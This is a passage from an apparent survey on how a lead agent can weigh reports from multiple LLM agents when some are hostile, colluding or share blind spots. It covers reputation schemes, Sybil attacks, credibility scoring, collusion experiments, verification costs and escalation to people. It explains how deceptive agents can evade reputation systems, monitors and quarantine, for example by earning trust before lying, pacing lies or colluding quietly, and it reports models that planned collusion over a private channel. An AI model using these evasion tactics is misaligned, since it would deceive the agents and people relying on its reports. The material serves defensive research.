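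Lee and colleagues also don't compare SAC with a majority vote on the agents' first answers. On HMMT-25, four of the seven agents were honest, and all four answered every question correctly before communicating, so a majority vote would have scored 100%. After six rounds of SAC, the majority was right on 93.3% of questions. SAC is more useful when weak agents can learn from strong ones. On MATH-500, it raised the weak agents' accuracy from 42% to 55% and the strong agents' from 68% to 72%.

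### What the proof covers

Lee and colleagues prove that every answer that survives an agent's filter scores at least as high as the lowest score the agent gave a reliable agent's answer. For a reliable agent, the argument is the same as for the trimmed mean. If an answer with a lower score survived, both it and the F answers discarded below it would have come from unreliable neighbours. The agent would then have F + 1 unreliable neighbours, which is more than the assumption allows.

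The scores in this proof are the receiving agent's own opinions. Suppose the agent scores its own correct answer at 0.7. Three honest neighbours reach the same answer by a method the agent finds hard to follow, and it scores them at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Three hostile neighbours send fluent arguments for a wrong answer and get 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9. With F = 3, the filter discards the honest neighbours' correct answers and keeps the hostile neighbours' wrong ones. The guarantee still holds, because 0.8 is higher than 0.4. The prompt in step 5 then instructs the model to prefer higher-scored answers, though it may keep its own answer if it believes that answer is correct.

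The numerical filter has a firmer guarantee because every honest agent ranks the same numbers in the same order, whereas a correctness score depends on the model that gives it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent may score its neighbours' correct answers low, discard them and remain wrong, however many reliable neighbours it has.

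## Deception and collusion among reporting agents

Agents that share a weakness agree with one another more often than independent agents would, and so do agents that collude. Agents with a shared weakness make the same mistakes whatever rule the aggregator uses to combine reports, so their past answers are a fair guide to their future ones. Colluding agents choose what to report, so if they know the rule, they can tailor their reports to exploit it.

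Suppose three reviewers answer 99 questions honestly and independently, then agree to tell the same lie on the hundredth. The lie changes the rate of agreement between any two of them by at most one percentage point, so neither copy detection nor agreement weights would expose it. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists several tactics that colluders can use. They can search for the most damaging wrong answer, support it with different arguments so that their reports look unrelated, or have only some members lie while the rest stay honest.

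### Trust earned on easy questions

*To trust or not to trust* (2025) uses the term "trust camouflage" for behaving well until other agents trust you and then attacking. Under the beta formula, an agent with g right answers and b wrong ones has odds of (g + 1)/(b + 1) of being right next time. An agent that answers 98 easy questions correctly therefore has odds of 99 to 1, enough to overrule two honest agents who are each right 90% of the time and have combined odds of 81 to 1. Even if the lead agent later discovers and records every lie, the liar can still overrule a single 90% agent on each of its first ten lies.

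Forgetting old outcomes limits the damage. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, a record never counts for more than ten outcomes, so the odds can't exceed 11 to 1. One discovered lie lowers them from that maximum to 5 to 1, but the liar needs only 16 more honest answers to bring them back above 9 to 1.

Any fixed threshold gives attackers a reason to pace their false reports this way. *DART* (2026) describes a system that quarantines agents with poor reputations. It tests the system against attackers that corrupt 60%, 70% or all of their outputs, and concedes that an attacker that understood the scoring could avoid quarantine by mixing honest and false answers.

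Random checks make it harder for an agent to time its lies to avoid detection. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) describes one scheme that fixes trust after a set of warm-up questions, so an agent can answer those honestly and lie later. Another scheme keeps updating trust on a random 20% of later questions. If checking a false answer always exposes the lie, an agent that lies ten times has an 11% chance of escaping notice, but one that lies once has an 80% chance. A lead agent should therefore check more often where a lie would do more harm.

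Zhang and colleagues propose MiniRep, a system that weights each agent by its current answer as well as its past performance. In their example, ten agents look for the centre of a circle. Seven give the right answer, (3, −1), and three highly trusted liars give (3, 1). A vote weighted only by past performance picks the wrong answer if the three liars carry more total weight than the other seven. MiniRep reduces an agent's weight if a small verifier model rates its answer as doubtful, if other agents disagree with it, or if its message shows signs of manipulation. It also caps the total weight of agents that run on the same base model.

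On competition mathematics problems, MiniRep averaged 62.0% under attack, compared with 54.4% for the best alternative, and it beat every alternative in 84 of 112 attack conditions. However, MiniRep has to know which base model each agent uses, and it relies partly on agreement among the answers, which becomes unreliable when most of the agents are hostile.

### Many identities under one controller

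In a *Sybil attack*, one party creates many identities to gain influence. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose many identities vouch for one another and build up clean histories. Another agent looking for a business partner sees what appears to be a popular, well-reviewed one and overlooks a genuine warning among the false praise. The paper's remedy is to trace identities to the person or company behind them and disregard endorsements that all lead back to the same one.

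Collusion among reviewers of agents already happens on a large scale. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines ERC-8004, a public system for registering and rating agents on blockchains, which attracted more than 170,000 registrations in its first few months. The researchers flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as part of coordinated Sybil activity, in which one party controls many identities. The median cost of faking or destroying a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two. Without the flagged reviews, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base had no valid feedback left.

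A receiving agent can protect itself by measuring how much trust reaches a source from agents it already knows, instead of counting the identities that endorse the source. *AgentValve* (2026) treats trust as a flow through a network in which every link has a limited capacity. Suppose a lead agent extends 10 units of trust to a familiar reviewer, who extends 3 units to a newcomer. The newcomer then creates 1,000 identities that trust one another without limit. Together, the identities can still receive at most 3 units from the lead agent, because all of that trust has to pass through the reviewer's link to the newcomer. The drawback is that an honest newcomer whom nobody in the network knows receives no trust.

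*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to records of 66 million payments by agents. In simulated attacks on the ratings that 813 buyers would see, manipulation cost 20% of those buyers' total spending. The researchers estimate that their ratings are about 23 times harder to manipulate than those of a standard recommendation method.

### False testimony about others

An agent with little experience of a source may ask other agents about it. Suppose the lead agent has seen a reviewer give nine right answers out of ten, so the beta formula gives an estimated reliability of 0.83. Two colluders each claim to have seen the reviewer fail 20 times. If the lead agent adds their counts to its own, the estimate falls to 0.19, and it will treat the honest reviewer's support for an answer as evidence that the answer is wrong.

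Colluders can do this without giving a wrong answer on a task, so their own records stay clean. They can also praise one another.

### Credibility scoring

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, avoid testimony by scoring every agent centrally. Each agent starts with a credibility of, for example, 0.5, and the system uses these scores as weights when it combines the answers. After each question it updates them:

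new credibility = old credibility × (1 + η × contribution × reward)

The reward ranges from −1 for a misleading team answer to 1 for a good one, and η controls how quickly the scores change.

When agents answer separately, the contribution is a *Shapley value*, a concept from game theory. It is the average change in reward when an agent joins the team, taken over all the orders in which the team could assemble. Suppose two honest agents give the right answer and a liar gives a wrong one. The reward is 1 if most of the team is right, −1 if most of it is wrong, and 0 if there is a tie or no answer. If the liar joins first, it lowers the reward from 0 to −1. If it joins after one honest agent, it lowers the reward from 1 to 0, and if it joins last, it changes nothing. The liar's Shapley value is therefore −2/3, and each honest agent's is 5/6. (The update formula needs care with negative values.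 When the team is wrong, a negative contribution times a negative reward would raise a liar's credibility.)

Shapley values are impractical when agents talk to each other, because removing one agent changes what the others would have said. In that case, a language model reads the discussion and divides the credit into shares that add up to one. In the paper's worked examples, the scores depend on how far a share is from the average. With five agents, a share of 20% leaves an agent's credibility unchanged, and a larger share lowers it if the team was wrong.

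The judge can fail to identify the agent responsible for a wrong answer. In one example, the team chose C when the right answer was B. One agent had answered C throughout, but the judge gave it exactly 20% of the credit, so it kept its credibility score, which was the highest in the team.

The method also needs a grader for every team answer, which could be a person, a program with an answer key or another language model. This outside feedback makes a hostile majority manageable because lying agents can't outvote the grader.

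Ebrahimi and colleagues tested teams of five small models, three of them hostile, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. In nearly every comparison, the same coordinator was more accurate with the scores than without them. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the scores raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 65% to 75.5%.

A plain majority vote did even better on GSM8K, although most of the agents were hostile. The hostile agents occasionally switched to the right answer during the discussion, so they may have been easier to defeat than committed attackers. They also lied from the beginning instead of building credibility first.

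On multiple-choice questions in mathematics and statistics, accuracy stayed at about 31% with one to four hostile agents, while simpler coordinators never exceeded 24%. The 31% result is still weak, since guessing among four options would score 25%.

The method works badly when the judge is weak. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the small Llama 3.2 as the judge reduced Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K by 54%. On coding problems, even GPT-4o mini often gave full marks to incorrect programs. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that if a judge is strong enough to prevent these failures, it might be simpler to have the judge do the task itself.

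### RAPS: trust in work and trust in testimony

*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RAPS, which has no central judge. Each agent keeps its own ratings of the others and can ask them for testimony. It rates a peer's work separately from the peer's honesty as a witness, so it can rely on a good programmer's code while ignoring what the programmer says about colleagues.

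All the ratings use beta counts and estimate the probability of misbehaviour, so a lower score is better. An agent asks its own language model to check each message it receives, and the result updates its rating of the sender's work. It then compares a witness's estimate with its own:

gap = |witness's estimate − own estimate| / √(variance of witness's estimate + variance of own estimate)

If the gap reaches a set tolerance, the agent lowers its rating of the witness. Otherwise, it adds the testimony, at reduced weight, to its overall rating of the peer.

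Suppose an agent has seen a peer misbehave once in ten messages, and the tolerance is 2. A lying witness who claims to have seen 18 failures out of 20 produces a gap of 5.5 and fails the test, but one who claims five out of ten produces a gap of 1.9 and passes. The test is weakest for unfamiliar peers, about whom the agent most needs testimony. If the agent has no experience of a peer, its estimate is so uncertain that the gap can't exceed 1.73, and every claim passes.

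Li, Zhang and colleagues tested RAPS on 153 MMLU questions with agents told to give misleading answers.

| Agents | RAPS | RAPS without reputation | Ordinary debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 honest | 88.2% | 86.9% | 85.0% |
| 4 honest, 1 hostile | 87.6% | 83.7% | 78.4% |
| 3 honest, 2 hostile | 84.3% | 69.3% | 62.1% |
| 2 honest, 3 hostile | 83.0% | 33.3% | 30.7% |
| 5 honest, 5 hostile | 86.3% | 53.6% | 47.7% |

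With three hostile agents out of five, RAPS scored about the same as one honest agent working alone, which got 82% to 84% depending on the prompt. That is a good result for a team with a hostile majority. But the experiment doesn't show whether separating work from testimony helped, because the hostile agents lied about the exam questions, not about their peers, and the comparison removed the whole reputation system at once. Most of the protection probably came from each agent directly checking the messages it received.

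RAPS is also vulnerable to agents that pace their lies. It avoids peers whose misbehaviour score is 0.7 or higher, and it uses a forgetting factor of 0.9. An agent that lied in every other message would never reach 0.7, even if its peers caught every lie.

### Collusion that stays on paper

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models collude when they have the opportunity. In one task, agents divide up software jobs so that the whole team does well. The researchers gave two of the agents a private channel and assessed their messages and actions separately. A language model rated the messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion. For actions, the researchers calculated the *coalition advantage*, which is how much closer the pair came to its own best results than the other agents came to theirs.

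Adding the channel without suggesting collusion raised the message score by 0.51 points across 19 models (95% interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval of −0.52 to 1.19 is consistent with no effect. The pair gained an advantage in 11 of the 19 models, close to what chance would produce. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward, it gained an advantage in 15 models.

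Nakamura and colleagues call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan to collude but then choose harmless actions. Two agents running Kimi-K2, for example, failed to take the jobs that would have benefited them most, even when they chose first. Agents can also gain an advantage without saying anything suspicious. A monitor that reads only messages would therefore raise false alarms and miss some real collusion.

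The message scores may overstate the problem. In one example of unprompted talk, an agent only told its partner which job it wanted and suggested they avoid duplicating work. GPT-4.1-mini provides some evidence of unprompted harmful action, as it showed a significant coalition advantage over 50 runs. But the researchers chose that model for the longer test because it had already shown a large effect.

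In another test, several hostile agents repeated the same false claim that a colleague was unavailable all week. Belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents repeating it, although the effect on the final meeting schedule was smaller. Showing every agent a reliable record of the colleague's availability reduced acceptance of the claim from 8 of 40 cases to none. When a monitor audited the private channel and posted any secret planning where the whole team could read it, the advantage of agents told to collude fell from 3.80 to 0.42.

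### A few trusted ratings against a hostile majority

If most agents are hostile, reports alone may not reveal which agents are honest. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) explain in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that the hostile agents can copy the honest agents' pattern of ratings, including how often they disagree with one another, but shuffle the items so that they praise the wrong ones. Both groups' ratings then have the same pattern, so an agent needs outside information to tell which group to believe.

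Steinhardt and colleagues prove that a small amount of such information is enough. Suppose 100 agents rate a large number of code changes, and at least 30 of the agents are reliable. The reliable agents mostly agree, so they form a group of at least 30. At most three separate groups of that size can exist among 100 agents, so the hostile agents can form at most two rival groups, however they coordinate. The lead agent tests ten randomly chosen changes itself and follows the group whose ratings best match its results. A rival group that is right about only half the changes has about a 1% chance of matching nine or more of the ten results.

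The lead agent should choose the ten changes after every agent has reported, because hostile agents that knew the choice in advance could report honestly on those ten and lie about the rest. The proof also assumes that the reliable agents err independently.

Each agent may rate only a few items, so two agents seldom rate the same ones and the program can't compare them directly. The program fills in the missing ratings by looking for a simple pattern in which many agents have the same preferences. It also limits how many items each agent can count as good, which keeps an agent from gaining influence by giving extreme ratings to everything.

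The number of trusted ratings and the number of ratings from each agent don't grow with the number of agents, provided the number of items grows no faster than the number of agents. Let α be the share of reliable agents, β the share of items to select, and ε the acceptable loss in their average quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the proof requires 1/(βε²) trusted ratings and 1/(βα³ε⁴) ratings from each agent. With α = 0.3, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, that is 200 trusted ratings and about 740,000 from each agent. Steinhardt and colleagues say the number for each agent can probably be reduced, but the theorem is not a practical method as it stands.

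The guarantee also covers only average quality. A hostile group that rates 999 changes honestly and lies about the one that matters would pass the test, so a few trusted ratings can't prevent this kind of deception.

### Returning a short list

A program with no trusted information can still narrow down the possibilities. In an earlier example, five honest agents estimated that a job would take about 50 seconds and five hostile agents reported 1,000. The median was 526.5, which is wrong whichever group is honest. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies *list-decodable learning*, in which a program returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth. In this example, the list would include both 50 and 1,000.

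Returning a short list of possible answers works because hostile reports that are hard to tell from honest ones can't change the result much. Suppose five of 20 agents are honest and report about 50 seconds. The 15 hostile agents can form at most three other groups of five, so a list of four answers is enough. If five of them report 60 to blend in with the honest agents, they move that group's average only from 50 to 55. If they scatter their reports widely, they don't form a group.

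Charikar and colleagues extend this to reports that contain many numbers. One answer on the list is then within roughly σ/√α of the true average, where σ measures the spread of honest reports and α is the fraction of reports that are honest. Reducing that fraction from one half to one eighth doubles the possible error.

In *semi-verified learning*, the program also has a few data points that it knows to be genuine, and it uses them to choose from the list of candidate answers. For example, if the list contains estimates of 50 and 1,000 seconds for a job, the lead agent can run the job once, see that it takes 51 seconds, and discard the 1,000-second estimate. The number of checks needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. If each check has an even chance of exposing each wrong answer, doubling the list requires about one more check.

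A list containing both answers to a single yes-or-no question is useless. The method is more helpful when each entry covers many questions, such as one group's verdicts on every code change. Checking a few of the changes can then show which group to follow on the rest.

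## Checking a disputed claim instead of weighing its sources

A lead agent can sometimes get evidence about a disputed claim itself by running a test, looking up a record or checking a proof. Track records, shared base models and narrow votes are evidence about the claim's sources. In the code-review dispute, the lone reviewer who reports a security hole might supply an input that should exploit it. If the lead agent runs the program on that input and the attack works, the hole exists regardless of how many reviewers said otherwise.

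A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. Suppose such attacks succeed against 80% of real holes and never against safe code. A failure is then five times as likely if the change is safe as if it has a hole, so it divides the odds of a hole by five and lowers the probability from 41% to 12%. This calculation uses the same odds rule, with the test result as one more report. But a blind spot that three reviewers share doesn't affect whether the attack works, so it's much safer to treat the result as independent of their votes.

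### When checking is cheaper than answering

Checking a completed Sudoku grid is much faster than solving the puzzle, because it only requires looking over each row, column and box. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) found the same asymmetry in web research tasks. Agents usually needed fewer searches and other tool calls to confirm a proposed answer than to find one, and the gap grew as tasks got harder.

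The same paper gives security as a counterexample, since code may be easy to write but showing that it has no holes can take a full audit. The lead agent therefore has an easy way to confirm the lone reviewer's yes but not the three noes. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that producing an answer can also be easier than checking one when many answers are acceptable, because the producer needs only one clearly acceptable answer while the checker must judge borderline ones.

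The evidence that language models are better at checking solutions than at producing them is weaker than it looks. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged the steps of their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems, and each judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. But a model could match the share it had written correctly just by approving every step, so exceeding that share is weak evidence that it checks well.

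The cheapest checks use an ordinary program instead of a language model. According to *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a program can check a rule in microseconds, while a model acting as judge takes seconds and costs money. For example, a program can compare two dates to check whether a company sent a disclosure within three days. But deciding whether a conflict of interest is serious enough to matter requires judgement, and a program that only searched for the word "conflict" would approve disclosures that nobody had assessed.

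### When a check is worth its price

A simple rule is to check when

chance that the current answer is wrong × cost of acting on it if it is wrong > price of the check

Suppose one change in ten contains a hole, so that after the four reviews the probability of a hole is 7.3%. If releasing a hole would cost $10,000, approving the change has an expected cost of $730, so a $100 security scan is worth considering. If a hole would cost only $1,000, the expected cost is $73, which is less than the price of the scan, and the lead agent should approve the change without it.

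The rule assumes the check is always right and correcting the answer costs nothing. Suppose instead that the scan is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is a hole, and that blocking a change costs $500 in delay. A clean scan lowers the probability of a hole to 0.9%, and an alarm raises it to 41%. The table gives the expected cost of each choice, assuming the lead agent takes the cheaper action after seeing the result.

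| Cost of releasing a hole | Approve without scanning | Scan first | Block without scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $73 | $173 | $500 |
| $10,000 | $730 | $252 | $500 |
| $100,000 | $7,297 | $600 | $500 |

In the top row, the lead agent would approve the change even after an alarm, because a 41% chance of losing $1,000 is better than a certain loss of $500. In the bottom row, it would block the change even after a clean scan. Paying for the scan is a waste in both cases because the result can't change the action. With these figures, scanning is the best choice when a hole would cost between about $2,700 and $44,000.

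Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, prove that this pattern holds generally when a check is imperfect but not too burdensome. As the potential harm from a mistake rises, the best choice changes from acting, to checking, to declining without a check. They apply this result to agents that rely on stored information. A remembered delivery address may be good enough for sending routine documents but need confirming before the agent ships something valuable, even though the memory is equally reliable in both cases.

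A program that values checks by how much they reduce the risk of a fixed action will never check anything. A scan, for example, doesn't lower the average risk of approving the change, because the 0.9% and 41% average out to the original 7.3% when weighted by how often each result occurs. The program has to compare the best action before the check with the best action after each possible result.

In a simulated environment where agents use software tools, a program built on this principle spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information. Neither approved any harmful action, by the study's main safety measure. Language models spend less efficiently when they choose the checks on their own. The models in Chu and Huang's benchmark bought 108 needless tests, 61 of which couldn't have lowered later costs even if they had been free.

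### Which votes to check

A team with many questions and a limited budget might check only the close votes. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) calculates when this works. In its model, nine workers answer a yes-or-no question. On 90% of questions, each worker has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. On the other 10%, a *shared failure* such as a misleading document raises every worker's chance of error to 80%, or to 90% in a harsher version of the model. A checker that is wrong 2% of the time can replace the majority's answer.

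The coordinator first has to know how close the vote was. Suppose three team leads each collect three votes and pass on only their team's majority. If two teams split two to one for yes and the third is unanimous for no, the coordinator sees two yeses and one no, although only four of the nine workers said yes. Such reversals occur in 54 of the 512 possible patterns of votes. With an 80% error rate during shared failures, they raise the share of wrong verdicts from 11.57% to 12.42%. If each lead passes on a count instead, the coordinator can work out the overall majority and its exact margin from three short messages.

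Krishnamaneni and Kurni's formulas give the following chances that the majority is wrong, before any check:

| Vote | Workers err 80% of the time in a shared failure | Workers err 90% of the time in a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | 26.0% | 20.8% |
| 6 to 3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| 7 to 2 | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| 8 to 1 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 9 to 0 | 10.0% | 24.3% |

The value of a check is the majority's chance of error minus the checker's. In the milder version, checks should go to the closest votes. Votes of 5 to 4 or 6 to 3 make up about a quarter of all cases. Checking all of them lowers the overall error rate from 11.57% to 7.93%, while checking the same number of cases at random lowers it only to 9.06%.

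In the harsher version, unanimous votes need checking most. Each worker errs fairly often, so all nine are right on only 13% of ordinary questions, but all nine are wrong on 39% of questions with a shared failure. Nearly a quarter of unanimous verdicts are therefore wrong, even though shared failures are rare. Checking the close votes gives an error rate of 9.98%, worse than the 9.41% from random checks. Making the same number of checks where the expected gain is largest gives an error rate of 6.73%.

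These are exact results for invented workers, and a small change in one assumption reverses the advice. A real team would need some questions with known answers at each margin to find out which version it resembles. Kohli's nine judges, described earlier, were wrong on 9.1% of their unanimous verdicts and on about 37% of the rest, so a team with that panel should check the disputed items first.

### Auditing the point where reasoning diverges

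When agents explain their answers, the lead agent can look for the specific point on which they disagree. Suppose the three reviewers who found no hole all wrote that the program cleans user input before it reaches the database, while the fourth wrote that the import function skips this step. The lead agent only has to read the import function to see whether the fourth reviewer is right, no matter how many reviewers assumed the opposite.

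*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* automates this with a system called AgentAuditor:

1. It splits each agent's explanation into short steps.
2. It merges steps that mean the same thing, so that the explanations form a tree. They share a trunk while the agents agree and branch where they differ.
3. At each branching point, a language model reads the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch. It chooses a branch by checking facts, arithmetic, logic and unsupported assumptions.
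4. It follows the chosen branch to the next fork, and eventually to an answer.

In one word problem about pizza, AgentAuditor rejected a branch that mixed up quantities from different pizza sizes and another that counted a person who wasn't in the problem.

The main test uses questions where the majority was wrong and at least one agent was right, so a vote scores zero. AgentAuditor chose the right answer in 65% of these cases on the school mathematics test GSM8K and in 82% on AMC competition problems. A model that judged the complete explanations was right in 7% and 73%. AgentAuditor also kept 97% and 92% of the answers the majority had got right, and it used 45% fewer tokens than the judge because it read only the parts in dispute.

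Overall accuracy rose by much less, about three percentage points on average over a majority vote, and by under one point on GSM8K with the strongest of the small models tested. Accuracy on AMC never exceeded 25%, probably because on most questions no agent had found the right answer. An audit also cannot catch a wrong assumption that every agent shares, since their explanations never diverge. The auditor is itself a language model, so to make it less likely to side with the larger group, the researchers trained it on pairs of branches in which the more popular one was sometimes wrong.

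### Minority Sentinel

Another approach relies mostly on how the agents behaved during the argument rather than on what they argued. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answer 1,754 questions alone and then discuss them for two rounds. The models ended up split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of those, or 25.5%. Always siding with the minority would therefore give the wrong answer on most of the split questions, so the problem is to recognise when the minority is right.

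Minority Sentinel describes each discussion with 22 measurements. Ten record behaviour, such as whether the minority held its position throughout, whether it introduced new arguments, and how often each side's reasoning was endorsed. Four describe the pattern of votes. The other eight are ratings of the reasoning by GPT-4o, which wasn't given the right answer. A classifier made of many small decision trees, trained on labelled discussions, estimates the probability that the minority is right, and the program overturns the majority only when that probability exceeds a threshold. He and colleagues set a separate threshold for each test, between 0.60 and 0.94, so that the program would keep at least 95% of correct majority answers.

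| Method | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.71 points |
| GPT-4o reads the discussion and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.37 points |

GPT-4o corrected more errors but overruled the majority too often. The behavioural measurements alone gave a gain of 1.25 points, so most of Minority Sentinel's success didn't depend on GPT-4o's ratings.

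The gain is small and probably overstated, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same predictions on which they measured it. The best single threshold for all six tests gave a gain of 1.08 points. On GSM8K, the program overturned 11 majorities and was right every time, but on a test of commonsense questions it was right three times out of five. A team that has a reliable check could use the classifier to choose which answers to check. Checking the 48 answers that Minority Sentinel overturned would have kept the 39 corrections and prevented the nine new errors.

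### Combining several lookups

Lookups can disagree too, and the rule for combining their results can matter as much as the choice of databases. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) built a benchmark for programs that detect faulty citations, including references to papers that don't exist. They searched for each cited paper's title in three databases (CrossRef, OpenAlex and arXiv), then applied different rules to the same results. The last column of the table applies the odds rule to a realistic case in which 2% of citations are faulty.

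| Flag a citation if | Faulty citations caught | Correct citations flagged | Chance that a flagged citation is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any database has no match | 83.5% | 72.9% | 2.3% |
| Fewer than half the databases have a match | 41.7% | 20.1% | 4.1% |
| No database has a match | 25.1% | 4.9% | 9.5% |

Each database is incomplete and often lacks real papers, so a record missing from just one is almost no evidence that a citation is faulty. Requiring all three databases to lack the paper cuts the false-alarm rate from 0.73 to 0.05, but it also misses most faulty citations, because many give a real title with the wrong authors or venue. A checker can catch these errors by also comparing the citation's details with any record it finds. The researchers' own program does this. It caught 82.0% of faulty citations and flagged 5.1% of correct ones, so about one flag in four would be genuine.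 They developed the program alongside the benchmark and treat its score as an upper bound.

Language models with search tools tended to follow the worst of these rules. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 could look up citations, its false-alarm rate more than tripled, to 43%, because it often flagged a paper after a single search found nothing. Searches can also fail for technical reasons. One database rejected the researchers' access key, and a program that treats such an error as "not found" would flag a paper it hadn't been able to check. A lookup should therefore have three possible results: found, not found and unable to check.

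### Checkers that share the error

A language model that checks another's answer may miss the same errors. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* with 37 models on nine sets of questions, measuring how much more accurate a model's answers would become if it kept trying until the checker accepted one. If a model is right 60% of the time, and the checker accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, then 82% of accepted answers are right. If the checker instead accepts 70% of the wrong ones, only 66% of accepted answers are right.

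Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checkers in the same family, and most from checkers in other families. Checking helped most on mathematical and logical questions. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or others in their family. A checker from another family is therefore the better choice, but the benefit may be limited, because errors in Kohli's panel were nearly as correlated between families as within them.

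Checking can even increase the error rate. When Krishnamaneni and Kurni assumed that the checker was always wrong during a shared failure, checking every question produced an error rate of 11.80%, slightly higher than the 11.57% with no checks.

Running a test doesn't have this weakness in the same way, because the computer executes the code regardless of any model's assessment of it. But someone has to write the test. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs from five language models and asked the models for tests that would expose the faults. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of faults, compared with 25% for tests written before any code. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes the mechanism, in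 which a model that reads faulty code may treat the faulty behaviour as intended and write a test that requires it.

Even if tests catch 25% of faults, passing them is weak evidence that a program is correct. If correct programs always pass, a pass lowers the odds of a fault by only a quarter. Konstantinou and colleagues had left out the easiest faults, so ordinary tests may do better. A lead agent should ask an agent that hasn't seen the code to write the tests from the task description.

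A formal proof checker is stricter still. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so a persuasive but invalid argument fails. The remaining risk is that the statement being proved doesn't match what people meant, in which case a flawless proof could establish the wrong thing. In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026), language models turned descriptions of programs into formal conditions that the output must satisfy. Among Claude 3.7's conditions that passed human-written tests, automatically generated tests showed that 9.6% were wrong, even though the original tests had exercised every branch of the code.

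### Abstaining and asking a person

If no practical check can settle a dispute and a mistake would be serious, an agent can decline to answer and refer the question to someone else. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) recommends that an agent partway through a task hand over to a stronger model when the expected cost of continuing exceeds the expected cost of handing over.

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for when to refer questions to people. Three models discuss a multiple-choice question and each gives a probability for every option. A program then averages the three probabilities for each option and compares the averages with a threshold, which it sets using questions with known answers. For example, if the right answer received an average probability of at least 12% on 95% of those questions, the program lists every option that reaches 12%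 on a new question. If the list contains one option, the program acts on that option. If it contains several, the program sends them to a person, and if it's empty, the program asks for a full review.

The right answer is then on the list at least about 95% of the time, provided that new questions resemble the labelled ones and the program fixes the number of discussion rounds in advance. This holds even if the models' stated probabilities are poor, although the lists will be longer. The 95% figure is an average over all questions, so it doesn't mean that 95% of the answers the program acts on are right.

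Such a rule is useful because discussion can hide a dispute. Of the questions on which the models first disagreed, 23.9% ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer. After the discussion, the program listed more than one option in 81.9% of all cases where the models agreed on a wrong answer, so a person would have seen them. Simple thresholds on the highest probability caught about as many, but without the guarantee or the list of plausible answers.

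False alarms also take up people's limited time. If 2% of citations were faulty, GPT-5.1 without search tools would raise about 24 false alarms for every real one, and someone would have to review them all. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger therefore consider the false-alarm rate the main factor in whether a checker is usable.

Some disputes are about values rather than facts, such as whether to remove an offensive post. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) argues that disagreement may be a lasting feature of these cases. If it is, more tests, lookups or discussion won't remove it. The paper suggests using the pattern of the agents' decisions and reasons to choose between deciding the case, inquiring further and escalating it.

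## Which guarantees hold when agents share training data

A lead agent that can't check a disputed claim has to rely on what it knows about the agents reporting it. Most methods for weighing reports come with a guarantee, such as that a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as more agents vote, or that a network can tolerate two faulty members. Agents that share training data can fail together, which many of these guarantees assume won't happen.

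### Two cases with the same reports

Suppose four reviewers judge 100 code changes, and three of them form a bloc that always gives the same answer. The fourth agrees with the bloc on 80 changes, and all four are right about those. The bloc could be right about all 20 contested changes, or the fourth reviewer could be. The lead agent receives the same 400 reports in either case.

A rule that uses only the reports must therefore treat both cases alike. A rule that follows the bloc on 15 of the contested changes gets 15 right if the bloc is correct and five if the fourth reviewer is. Tossing a coin for each contested change gets ten right on average in both cases. No rule can guarantee a higher average, because any gain in one case is an equal loss in the other.

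The argument has three premises:

1. The aggregator sees only the reports.
2. On contested questions, the bloc may be right as a group or wrong as a group.
3. Both possibilities can produce identical reports.

So on contested questions with two possible answers, no rule is guaranteed to be right more than half the time. Following the bloc may still work very well, but the lead agent can't tell from the reports whether it will. Knowing that the reviewers are accurate doesn't help, because each is right at least 80% of the time overall in both cases. Reviewing more changes or adding more members to the bloc doesn't help either.

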